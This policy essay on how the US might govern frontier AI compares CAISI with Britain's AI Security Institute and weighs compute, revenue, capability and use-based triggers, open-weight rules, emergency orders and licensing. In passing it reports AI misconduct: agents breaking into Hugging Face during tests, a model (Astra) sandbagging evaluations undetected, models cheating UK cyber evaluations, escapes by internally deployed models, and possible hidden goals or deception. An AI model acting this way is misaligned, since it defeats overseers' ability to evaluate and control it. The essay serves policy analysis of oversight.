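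CAISI has nevertheless recruited some very good people. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions, and Transformer reports that the center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Some researchers will evidently take a large pay cut to do this work, but the government has to let them do it and have openings for others. In December 2025, CAISI invited engineers and scientists to get in touch. By September 30, 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams, covering subjects such as cyber, chemistry and biology, and agent security, all marked "not hiring at this time".

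### Britain's larger institute

Britain has no AI developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, but its testing agency, the AI Security Institute, is much larger than its American counterpart, CAISI. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, counting only the $10 million a year from Congress. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's total budget.

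Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each credited the British institute with finding multiple vulnerabilities, while neither credited CAISI with any. This suggests that the British institute found more, but the reports aren't a fair count because companies choose which findings to mention and some of CAISI's may be classified.

Like CAISI, the British institute has no direct power to regulate. Its staff can't order OpenAI to fix a vulnerability, and OpenAI could stop giving them access. But American companies have good reason to listen to them, because they work closely with Britain's cybersecurity agency and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

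### CAISI's year

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. An elected administration is entitled to choose its own officials, and it could reasonably worry about a director who had just left one of the companies CAISI tests, but that worry was just as obvious before it hired Burns.

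The next director, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department and the White House. Fall resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily. A department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but still hadn't as of November 8.

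In June, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on June 26 (Budd, 2026). He supported giving the NSA a role in testing but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible". His best example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. CAISI had publicly reported serious security flaws in them, and American businesses could use the results to avoid unsafe models. A complete halt to publication also blocks such warnings, although there is much less reason to protect a Chinese company's secrets.

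Budd addressed the letter to two White House officials, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, and only copied Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. Cairncross and Kratsios turned out to be the ones in charge. Lutnick had invited them to help manage the center in the spring, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

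### Money, authority or political standing?

CAISI is short of money, legal authority and influence. In 2026, the lack of influence seems to have mattered most.

More money would help, but much of the shortage is the administration's choice. NIST's main research account is worth about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that the agency's leaders can reallocate roughly 70% of it. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible portion. This would mean cutting other research, but it wouldn't require a new law. But the extra $69 million would not have kept Burns in the job or allowed CAISI to publish.

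Legal authority is also only part of the explanation, since the British institute has done well without it. Developers have mostly given both agencies access. If a company refused, CAISI would badly need a legal right of access. It would also need that right to see what companies don't volunteer, which may be the most important information.

The shutdown of Fable and Mythos is the clearest evidence that CAISI's main problem was its lack of influence over decisions. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before Lutnick's letter, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer reports that CAISI had only a peripheral role in the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

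Moving CAISI's leaders closer to the White House could fix this. ABC News reports that some people expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps funding, while critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. The British example suggests that being close to the head of government isn't harmful in itself. The danger in Washington comes from combining that closeness with secrecy, because the public wouldn't know if CAISI found a favored company's model dangerous and the White House overruled the finding.

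Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a stable job, but it wouldn't make a president listen to CAISI. A law would come closer to doing that if it required officials to get CAISI's written assessment before restricting a model and to explain any disagreement to Congress.

### What only a government has

A developer knows its model better than any official does, but it may know little about the people who would misuse it. Intelligence agencies may know which terrorist groups are looking for a pathogen, what equipment they have, and which step they are stuck on. A model that helps with that step is much more dangerous than one that helps with a step they have already mastered, but a company working from public information can't tell which step they are stuck on.

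Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because checking whether a model gives accurate help with a bomb design requires classified knowledge. Energy Department scientists have that knowledge, and CAISI can work with them. Governments can also compare developers. Anthropic doesn't know what OpenAI's unreleased models can do, but an agency that tested both companies' models would notice if one company's safeguards were much weaker.

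Companies also have no equivalent of the government's legal powers. If CAISI's testers suspected a developer of giving them a weaker version of its model than the one its own engineers were using, today they could only ask. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, but the company could decline to answer. A subpoena, which is an enforceable demand for documents or testimony, would let officials get the company's records of both versions, and a right of inspection would let them run the internal version themselves. Penalties would give the company a reason to cooperate before officials used either power.

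Congress could give CAISI some of these powers without making it a regulator. The Federation of American Scientists suggests studying incident reporting and subpoena powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence from airlines. It can't make rules for airlines or fine them for unsafe practices, so its influence comes from publishing what it finds.

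Publishing its test results also helps make a safety agency legitimate. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the results with the public, and set national standards, ABC News reports. Voters can replace the politicians in charge, and a carmaker that thinks a standard is unlawful can sue. Nobody elected the executives who decide whether a frontier model is safe enough, and most of the people at risk have no say. But a government loses much of this advantage over companies when it tests in secret and doesn't explain its decisions.

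### Could officials work inside the companies?

Banks also know far more about their own risks than any outsider, so federal supervisors assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. Some examiners have worked for years from desks inside the bank. They can look at any of the bank's records and question its officers under oath. They read internal risk reports, check whether the bank follows its own rules, and can demand changes before anything goes wrong. Their findings are mostly confidential, so a bank can't withhold a document on the grounds that a competitor might read it.

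Similar teams at the frontier developers could have been useful in 2026. Before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI wasn't monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. Even an examiner who wasn't a brilliant researcher could have discovered this by asking for a list of those runs and checking which ones had monitoring. Examiners could also have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's published assessment and compared it with what they were seeing at other companies.

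Five examiners at each of five developers would cost $8.75 million a year at IFP's rate. That is more than half of CAISI's current budget, but Congress wouldn't have to pay for it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges those banks fees, and New York and Illinois already plan to charge large frontier developers for administering their laws. If examiners worked on a company's own computers, the company also wouldn't have to move its weights to a government facility, where they would be another target for spies.

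The comparison with banks is weaker when examiners have to judge what they find. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, but there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to deceive its developer. Examiners could learn many of the facts that a company knows and officials don't, such as which safeguards were switched off during a test. But placing them inside the company wouldn't reveal facts that nobody knows, such as whether a model has hidden goals that its tests missed.

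Examiners can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, found that supervisors underestimated some of the bank's weaknesses and did not make it fix others quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. AI examiners would need clear authority to escalate a warning, and a deadline for the company to respond, because a new model can go from first warning to release in less than a month, as Astra did.

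### Catching up and checking

The America First Policy Institute describes the federal government as "structurally unable" to do its part in AI because of low pay, slow hiring and cumbersome purchasing. The institute wants to fix these problems and give CAISI more money. A sceptic could agree about the problems but doubt that these changes would be enough. Even at $84 million, CAISI would have one-fortieth of the average yearly spending in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. By the time its staff had learned to test one generation of models, companies would be training the next. An agency in that position might approve whatever companies gave it, so the government would be endorsing judgments it couldn't make itself. Or it might overreact to something that better-informed people knew was minor, as Anthropic says officials did with the Fable jailbreak.

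The usual reply is that officials don't have to build a frontier model, only check the work of people who do. A tax inspector can audit a company without being able to run it. Checking also takes much less hardware. In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for a government testing cluster. A single xAI data center had about 200,000 when the memo appeared.

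This reply holds for much of what a regulator does. Officials can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the results support its conclusions, and whether its safeguards survive a determined attack. The British institute's findings show that outsiders can catch problems the developer's own staff missed.

But checking is much better at finding faults than at showing that there aren't any. One successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but if testers try for a month without success, they may just not have been good enough. Testers often have to try different tools and instructions to discover what a model can do, so an agency with less skill and computing power than the developer will tend to underestimate the model. The model may also underperform on purpose, as Astra was able to do without being caught. A modest group of examiners with a legal right of access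 could tell the public whether a company was keeping its promises, but they couldn't guarantee that its next model was safe, which the company can't currently do either.

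## Should rules apply to the model, the company or the use?

Lawmakers have to decide whom a law covers before they decide what a developer must do. The condition that brings someone under a law is called its trigger. California, New York and Illinois use training compute and revenue. Executive Order 14409 uses a model's hacking ability, and a Colorado law uses the kind of decision an AI system influences. A company that doesn't meet the trigger can ignore the rest of the law, yet triggers get less attention than audits or fines.

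### Counting operations

A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts. For a language model that uses all its weights on every token (a word or part of one), the usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

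Compute gives officials an earlier warning than any other measure of a model. It also tracks capability closely for a given type of model and is fairly easy to measure and verify, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. A high threshold spares small companies because they can't afford that much computing. Officials can also see who is scaling up by following purchases of chips and energy, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out.

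But compute has become a worse guide to capability since legislators settled on a threshold of 10^26 training operations. OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, gives better answers the longer it runs, and a count of training operations leaves out that running time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that the smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and math, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 even though it probably took less compute to train. *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that OpenAI had used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training.

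Companies could also game the compute count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed training runs, or the computing that one model uses to write training data for another. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the original run and later modifications but doesn't mention data. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and uses its answers to train a smaller model with 10^25. This technique is called distillation, and an early example kept 97% of the original model's abilities for about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The company would still be a frontier developer because of the large model, but the small one arguably wouldn't be a frontier model, so the company could sell it without publishing a transparency report.

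### A threshold that can only go up

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so more and more models exceed any given threshold. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. But better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for any particular capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

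The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This limit matters more the faster the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ *r*³ in three years. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated *r* at about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

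| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over three years | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10^23 |
| 50-fold | 125,000-fold | 8 × 10^20 |

On the middle estimate, a hundred chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, could train the model in about twelve days. If today's frontier models can help someone build a biological weapon, a start-up could then train an equally dangerous model with a thousandth of the compute that triggers the law.

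These rates are very uncertain, and Ho's is a guess. MIRI, a nonprofit that favors halting frontier development, estimates about 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the gains grow with the size of the training run, so a small developer would benefit less than the table implies. Its results imply 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10^23 operations, or about 11-fold over three years, though it leaves out improvements in data. Even at that rate, the model would need only about 9 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold.

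Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It should rise as the leading companies' training runs grow if Congress wants to single out those companies. But it should fall if Congress wants to cover every model that could contribute to a catastrophe, because a model that can help make a pathogen doesn't become safer when better models appear. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives suggests the second purpose, since it directs officials to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". However, it allows officials only to raise the threshold.

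There is a decent case for this restriction, because it stops a regulator from gradually extending its reach to universities and small companies. Congress could still lower the threshold, but that would mean waiting for another statute. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wants officials to be able to move the threshold in either direction. The European Commission can already amend its thresholds, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

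But lowering the threshold eventually stops working. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a compute rule would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Three companies and three tiers

The FRONTIER Act based its tiers on compute, revenue and AI spending. Its lowest tier covered every frontier developer, with the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws. A developer would become "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The "very large" tier required more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period.

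Here is how the bill would classify three invented companies:

| | Largest training run | Revenue over 36 months | Development spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a research company with nothing on sale | 3 × 10^26 | $0 | $12 billion | Frontier developer |
| Birch, which sells a popular chatbot | 5 × 10^26 | $9 billion | $14 billion | Very large |
| Cedar, which trains small, efficient models | 6 × 10^25 | $900 million | $2 billion | Not covered |

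Every duty in the bill would apply to Birch. It would have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor, register with the Commerce Department, report on the risks of internal use, and retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private, government-licensed body that would judge whether Birch's precautions are adequate.

Alder has spent almost as much as Birch, but it would only have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it released a frontier model. Since it hasn't released anything, only the incident reports would apply for now. It could use its model internally for years without a safety framework. If it earned $51 million, it would move into the middle tier, but it wouldn't need an IVO until its revenue passed $5 billion. The state laws have much the same gap, because their heavier duties start at $500 million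 in annual revenue.

Cedar meets both financial tests for the middle tier and would have no duties, even if its newest model could do everything Birch's could do a year earlier.

King notices the problem with companies like Alder and suggests replacing "and" with "or", so that either revenue or spending would put a developer in the top tier. That would cover Alder, but it would also cover a supermarket chain with $100 billion in revenue that trained a single frontier model for $300 million. A test based on spending alone would be better. Revenue is some indication of whether a company can afford to comply, but a company that can spend $12 billion on development can afford an auditor.

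The financial thresholds will go out of date too, though it makes sense to let officials raise these. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that went on serving customers, which wouldn't count as development. Companies can also exploit this distinction, because the same chips can serve customers during the day and train a new model at night, and accountants have to divide the cost.

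A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries. The bill tries to prevent this by adding up the figures for a developer and its affiliates. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it would miss a subsidiary the developer owned directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a judge might well interpret the definition to include such subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan aren't very worried about this kind of evasion. Courts already have ways of dealing with it, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and it would be fairly obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

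### Why regulate the company?

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers as companies, whichever models they are building. (Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.) Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, so Alder would be covered long before it had a product.

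Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug maker, because the safety of its models depends on continuous monitoring and on how well it deals with new attacks. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution.

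Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an idea for a better training method and use it to build a powerful model without taking any weights. Or a developer might have a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model trained on secret data about pathogens. Each could pass its own safety test, but the two would be dangerous if used together.

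Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune their models and connect them to new tools. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have had to write criteria for when such a change is substantial enough to require a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities they have found, and also whenever they make a decision that significantly increases the risk.

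The most serious objection is that dangerous capabilities won't stay inside the biggest companies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the best models available for download performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the same is true of other dangers, a rule that covers only the leaders gives everyone else some months to prepare. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but argue that the leaders would still need special rules. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone behind the leaders, beyond a large investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

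Lawmakers can combine the model-based and company-based approaches. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use a company's models to decide whether it is covered, then impose some duties on the company as a whole, such as explaining how it governs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step. But a company like Cedar can escape the company-wide duties by staying under the compute threshold.

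### Testing what a model can do

The most direct approach is to regulate models that turn out to be dangerous. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and the British institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

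A test like this would catch a dangerous model even if little compute or money went into it. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Moonshot has only about 300 employees and was short of chips.

But the results are hard to turn into a legal threshold. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A law covering any model that "can" complete the attack would include K3, but one requiring success in half the attempts would not. Testers also have to decide how long a model may work on a task and which tools it gets. Scores can be too low or too high, since Astra was able to underperform on purpose, and UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

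A capability trigger also gives developers a reason to run easy tests, or none, because finding a dangerous ability would bring new duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be especially harmful now, because the public still depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models. Test results also come only after the developer has trained much or all of the model.

Capability therefore works better as an extra trigger than as the only one. Spending or compute could determine who has to submit models for testing, and the results could determine how strict the duties are. King suggests something similar for smaller models. Officials would choose a set of demanding benchmarks and treat any model that scored high enough on at least one as a frontier model, whatever its training compute. Somebody would still have to test the models of a company like Cedar.

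### Colorado and the case for regulating use

People can use the same AI model to write a poem or to reject a mortgage application. Supporters of use-based regulation would regulate the mortgage decision rather than the model. Such rules target the uses that cause harm, apply equally to models too small to meet a compute threshold, and leave developers free to experiment. They can also rely on agencies that already understand lending or medicine. Governor Gavin Newsom made part of this argument when he vetoed California's SB 1047.

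Colorado tried this approach in 2024 with a law on "high-risk" AI systems, but replaced it before it took effect. The law would have required yearly impact assessments and made developers and users take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Critics said this would stifle innovation, and the replacement dropped both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

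Governor Jared Polis signed the narrower law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It applies when an automated system processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about a person's job, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or essential government services, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). If a Denver landlord uses AI to rank applicants for an apartment, a rejected applicant can correct wrong information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

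Colorado's new AI law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The attorney general must finish the detailed rules before then (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026).

The obvious way to evade such a law is to have an employee approve whatever the system recommends and then claim the employee made the decision. Exemptions are another gap. The privacy group EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries likely to use these systems are exempt.

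Use-based rules can also be more burdensome than they sound, because far more companies use AI than build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that defined "decision" so broadly that a business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media. The "materially influences" test in Colorado's new law should exclude many such cases, but the attorney general and the courts will have to decide which ones.

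For frontier models, the bigger problem is that some of the worst harms can occur before there is a customer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while being tested. A spy who steals the weights of an unreleased model won't obey a rule about its use. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites recent escapes by internally deployed models and accepts that existing institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate such risks. Legislators could define internal testing as a "use", but that rule would in effect regulate developers. A customer also can't do much about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

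Use-based regulation works well against unfair decisions about loans and apartments but poorly against catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act treated the two problems separately and would have left the states free to regulate how people use AI.

### Models that nobody can recall

All of this becomes harder when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model, run it on their own machines and change it. A hospital can use one without sending patients' data to the developer, and researchers can study how it works. But the developer can't withdraw the copies or see what people do with them. It also can't rely on the model to refuse harmful requests, because other people can remove the safety training. Researchers did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

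In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act as capabilities grew. That conclusion looks weaker now that open models are four to seven months behind on hacking.

A compute trigger can impose duties on the original developer while that developer still controls the model, but it works poorly for people who modify the model afterward. The FRONTIER Act's compute count includes the original training run, so a start-up that downloaded a frontier model and fine-tuned it for $200 might have become a frontier developer itself, though the wording is unclear.

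Revenue is an even worse guide, because a company that gives its model away may earn little from it. Alder could publish the weights of its $12 billion model without a safety framework or an audit. The bill would have required a transparency report on publication and, if the danger was imminent, would have let the commerce secretary order Alder to stop. But an order issued after publication would have bound only Alder, related companies and people knowingly acting with them, so anyone else with a downloaded copy could have kept using it.

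A rule on how AI is used still applies after a model has been published for download. Colorado's law will cover a landlord who runs a downloaded model as well as one who pays for a chatbot. But use rules will do little to deter a criminal who already plans to break a more serious law.

Tested capability is the best trigger for rules on open-weight models, provided that the tests happen before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tying each release to concrete, testable safety criteria and keeping the weights private if the model fails. Testers would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. They would also have to leave a safety margin, because the weights can't be recalled after release and users will keep finding better tools and methods for using them.

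Governments can test a model before its weights are published, as they did with Kimi K3. Moonshot offered the model as a service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and the British institute released their results on July 23, including the finding that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But they had no power to make Moonshot, a Chinese company, delay publication.

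The best argument against strict American limits on open weights is that if American developers kept their weights private, some users would switch to Chinese models with weaker safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access, on its own, moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. This is convincing for a model that is no more dangerous than those already available for download, but much weaker for a model well ahead of them, because publishing it would give criminals and foreign governments a capability they might otherwise have waited months to get.

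## Should a company need permission to build or release a model?

An American developer can train and release any model it likes unless officials find a law they can use to stop it. Anyone who wants stricter rules has to decide what should happen when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, did not show whether the risk was low or high. A company could release a model with results like those if the government had only an emergency power, because officials couldn't show that the model was dangerous, but not if the law required approval, because the company couldn't show that it was safe.

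The table lists the main options, starting with the least restrictive.

| | Who decides | On what evidence | Who has to prove their case | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order (FRONTIER Act) | The commerce secretary | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | The government | A hearing at the department, then federal court |
| Power to block a release (Senate draft) | The federal government | Signs that a model is unsafe | Unsettled, though the company may have to show it took reasonable steps | Federal court |
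| Approval of every release (as for drugs) | A regulator | The company's tests, which the regulator checks | The company | Usually the regulator, then a court |
| License to train (proposed in 2023) | A regulator | Training plans, security and the company's record | The company | Usually the regulator, then a court |
| Ban (Sanders–Casar bill) | Congress, in advance | What the system can do | A prosecutor, who has to prove only that the ban covers the system | The criminal courts |

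### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the July House text of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the evidence, and wouldn't have to warn the company first if the danger was too imminent to wait.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, 2027. The company has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by April 10. For the hearing, the company can see everything the secretary relied on, and the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order lapses by April 15, after 45 days, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, in this case until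 July 14. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The company can't challenge a provisional order in court, except by arguing that the law itself is unconstitutional. A federal judge in Washington can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. Each day of disobedience could cost $10 million, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

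The Fable and Mythos shutdown lasted eighteen days, so Anthropic would probably not have reached a judge under section 8 either. But Lutnick would have had to tell the company what would get the order lifted, and to send Congress a copy within three days. House members had to ask for that kind of information by letter. Section 8 would also have been the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. (An official could still try to get around this by giving some other reason.)

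Section 8 also deals with distillation, which can produce a small model that falls below the compute threshold. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order would cover any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's answers.

The weakest part of section 8 is its trigger. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the secretary would need to find only that a risk exists today, which is much easier than finding that a disaster is about to happen. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the opposite complaint, that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Both criticisms can be right, because the bill requires the possible harm to be very large but doesn't specify how likely it must be.

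The secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order, but only "if the Secretary has published methods" for making one. A secretary who never publishes methods could skip the assessment. Congress could fix that by requiring CAISI to publish the methods.

Other emergency proposals have less detail. In November, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promised that the SAFE AI Act would include "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with due process for companies, but the sponsors were still collecting comments on the text. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge instead. Developers would have to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their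 models, which is sensible to require before an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discusses these proposals and a similar one from California, and argues that an emergency power is of little use if nobody knows what evidence triggers it or has tested the shutdown.

### The Senate's duty of care

In late summer 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would go further: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), their draft would give developers a "duty of care", a legal duty to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge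 that decision in federal court. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of these risks.

Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. A company wouldn't need permission to release a model, but it would need to have its evidence ready in case the secretary asked for it.

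Much would depend on the meaning of "reasonable", which the negotiators don't seem to have defined publicly. If it meant doing what other frontier developers do, the companies would in effect set the standard for one another. If it meant taking every precaution worth its cost, officials could demand some that no company takes today.

The senators also disagreed about which risks to cover and who should run the tests. Cruz described the bill as covering biological and nuclear threats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test for dangerous hacking ability as well. Most of 2026's scares involved hacking, including Fable, Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face, so a law limited to biological and nuclear threats might not have applied to any of them.

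*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) still described the bill as the most likely route to action in 2026. By September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, and none seems to have taken place since. Democrats will control the committee from January. Cantwell already has her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), so a Senate bill in 2027 may well start from it. Trump has said that existing law gives him adequate tools.

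### Mandatory tests that a model can fail

On September 29, 2025, two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the bill that comes closest to requiring approval before release. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program, and a developer that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Fines for a full year of noncompliance would total at least $365 million, far above those in the state laws. The department could also demand a model's code, weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

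Under the bill, a company must take part in the tests to release a model, but it could release one that did badly. This isn't quite an approval system, though people often describe it as one. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) says the department would get no actual power of oversight, but expects the information requirement and the fines to work as regulation anyway. That is plausible, since few executives would want to release a model that government scientists had just called dangerous. The bill provides no new money, and requires the department to recommend a system of federal oversight to Congress every year.

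The bill has been in committee since its introduction. In September 2026, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same week, the advocacy group ARI and more than a dozen other organizations asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation, but they didn't ask for approval of each model either (ARI, 2026).

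OpenAI's June proposal includes a weaker version of mandatory testing. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A commentary on the proposal by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If an agency had to approve every model, understaffing would delay the companies instead.

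### A license to train

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, is the best-known early case for licensing. They argued that frontier models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent, and models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance. Because fines come only after a company breaks the rules, they suggested that governments could require a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps also to develop one.

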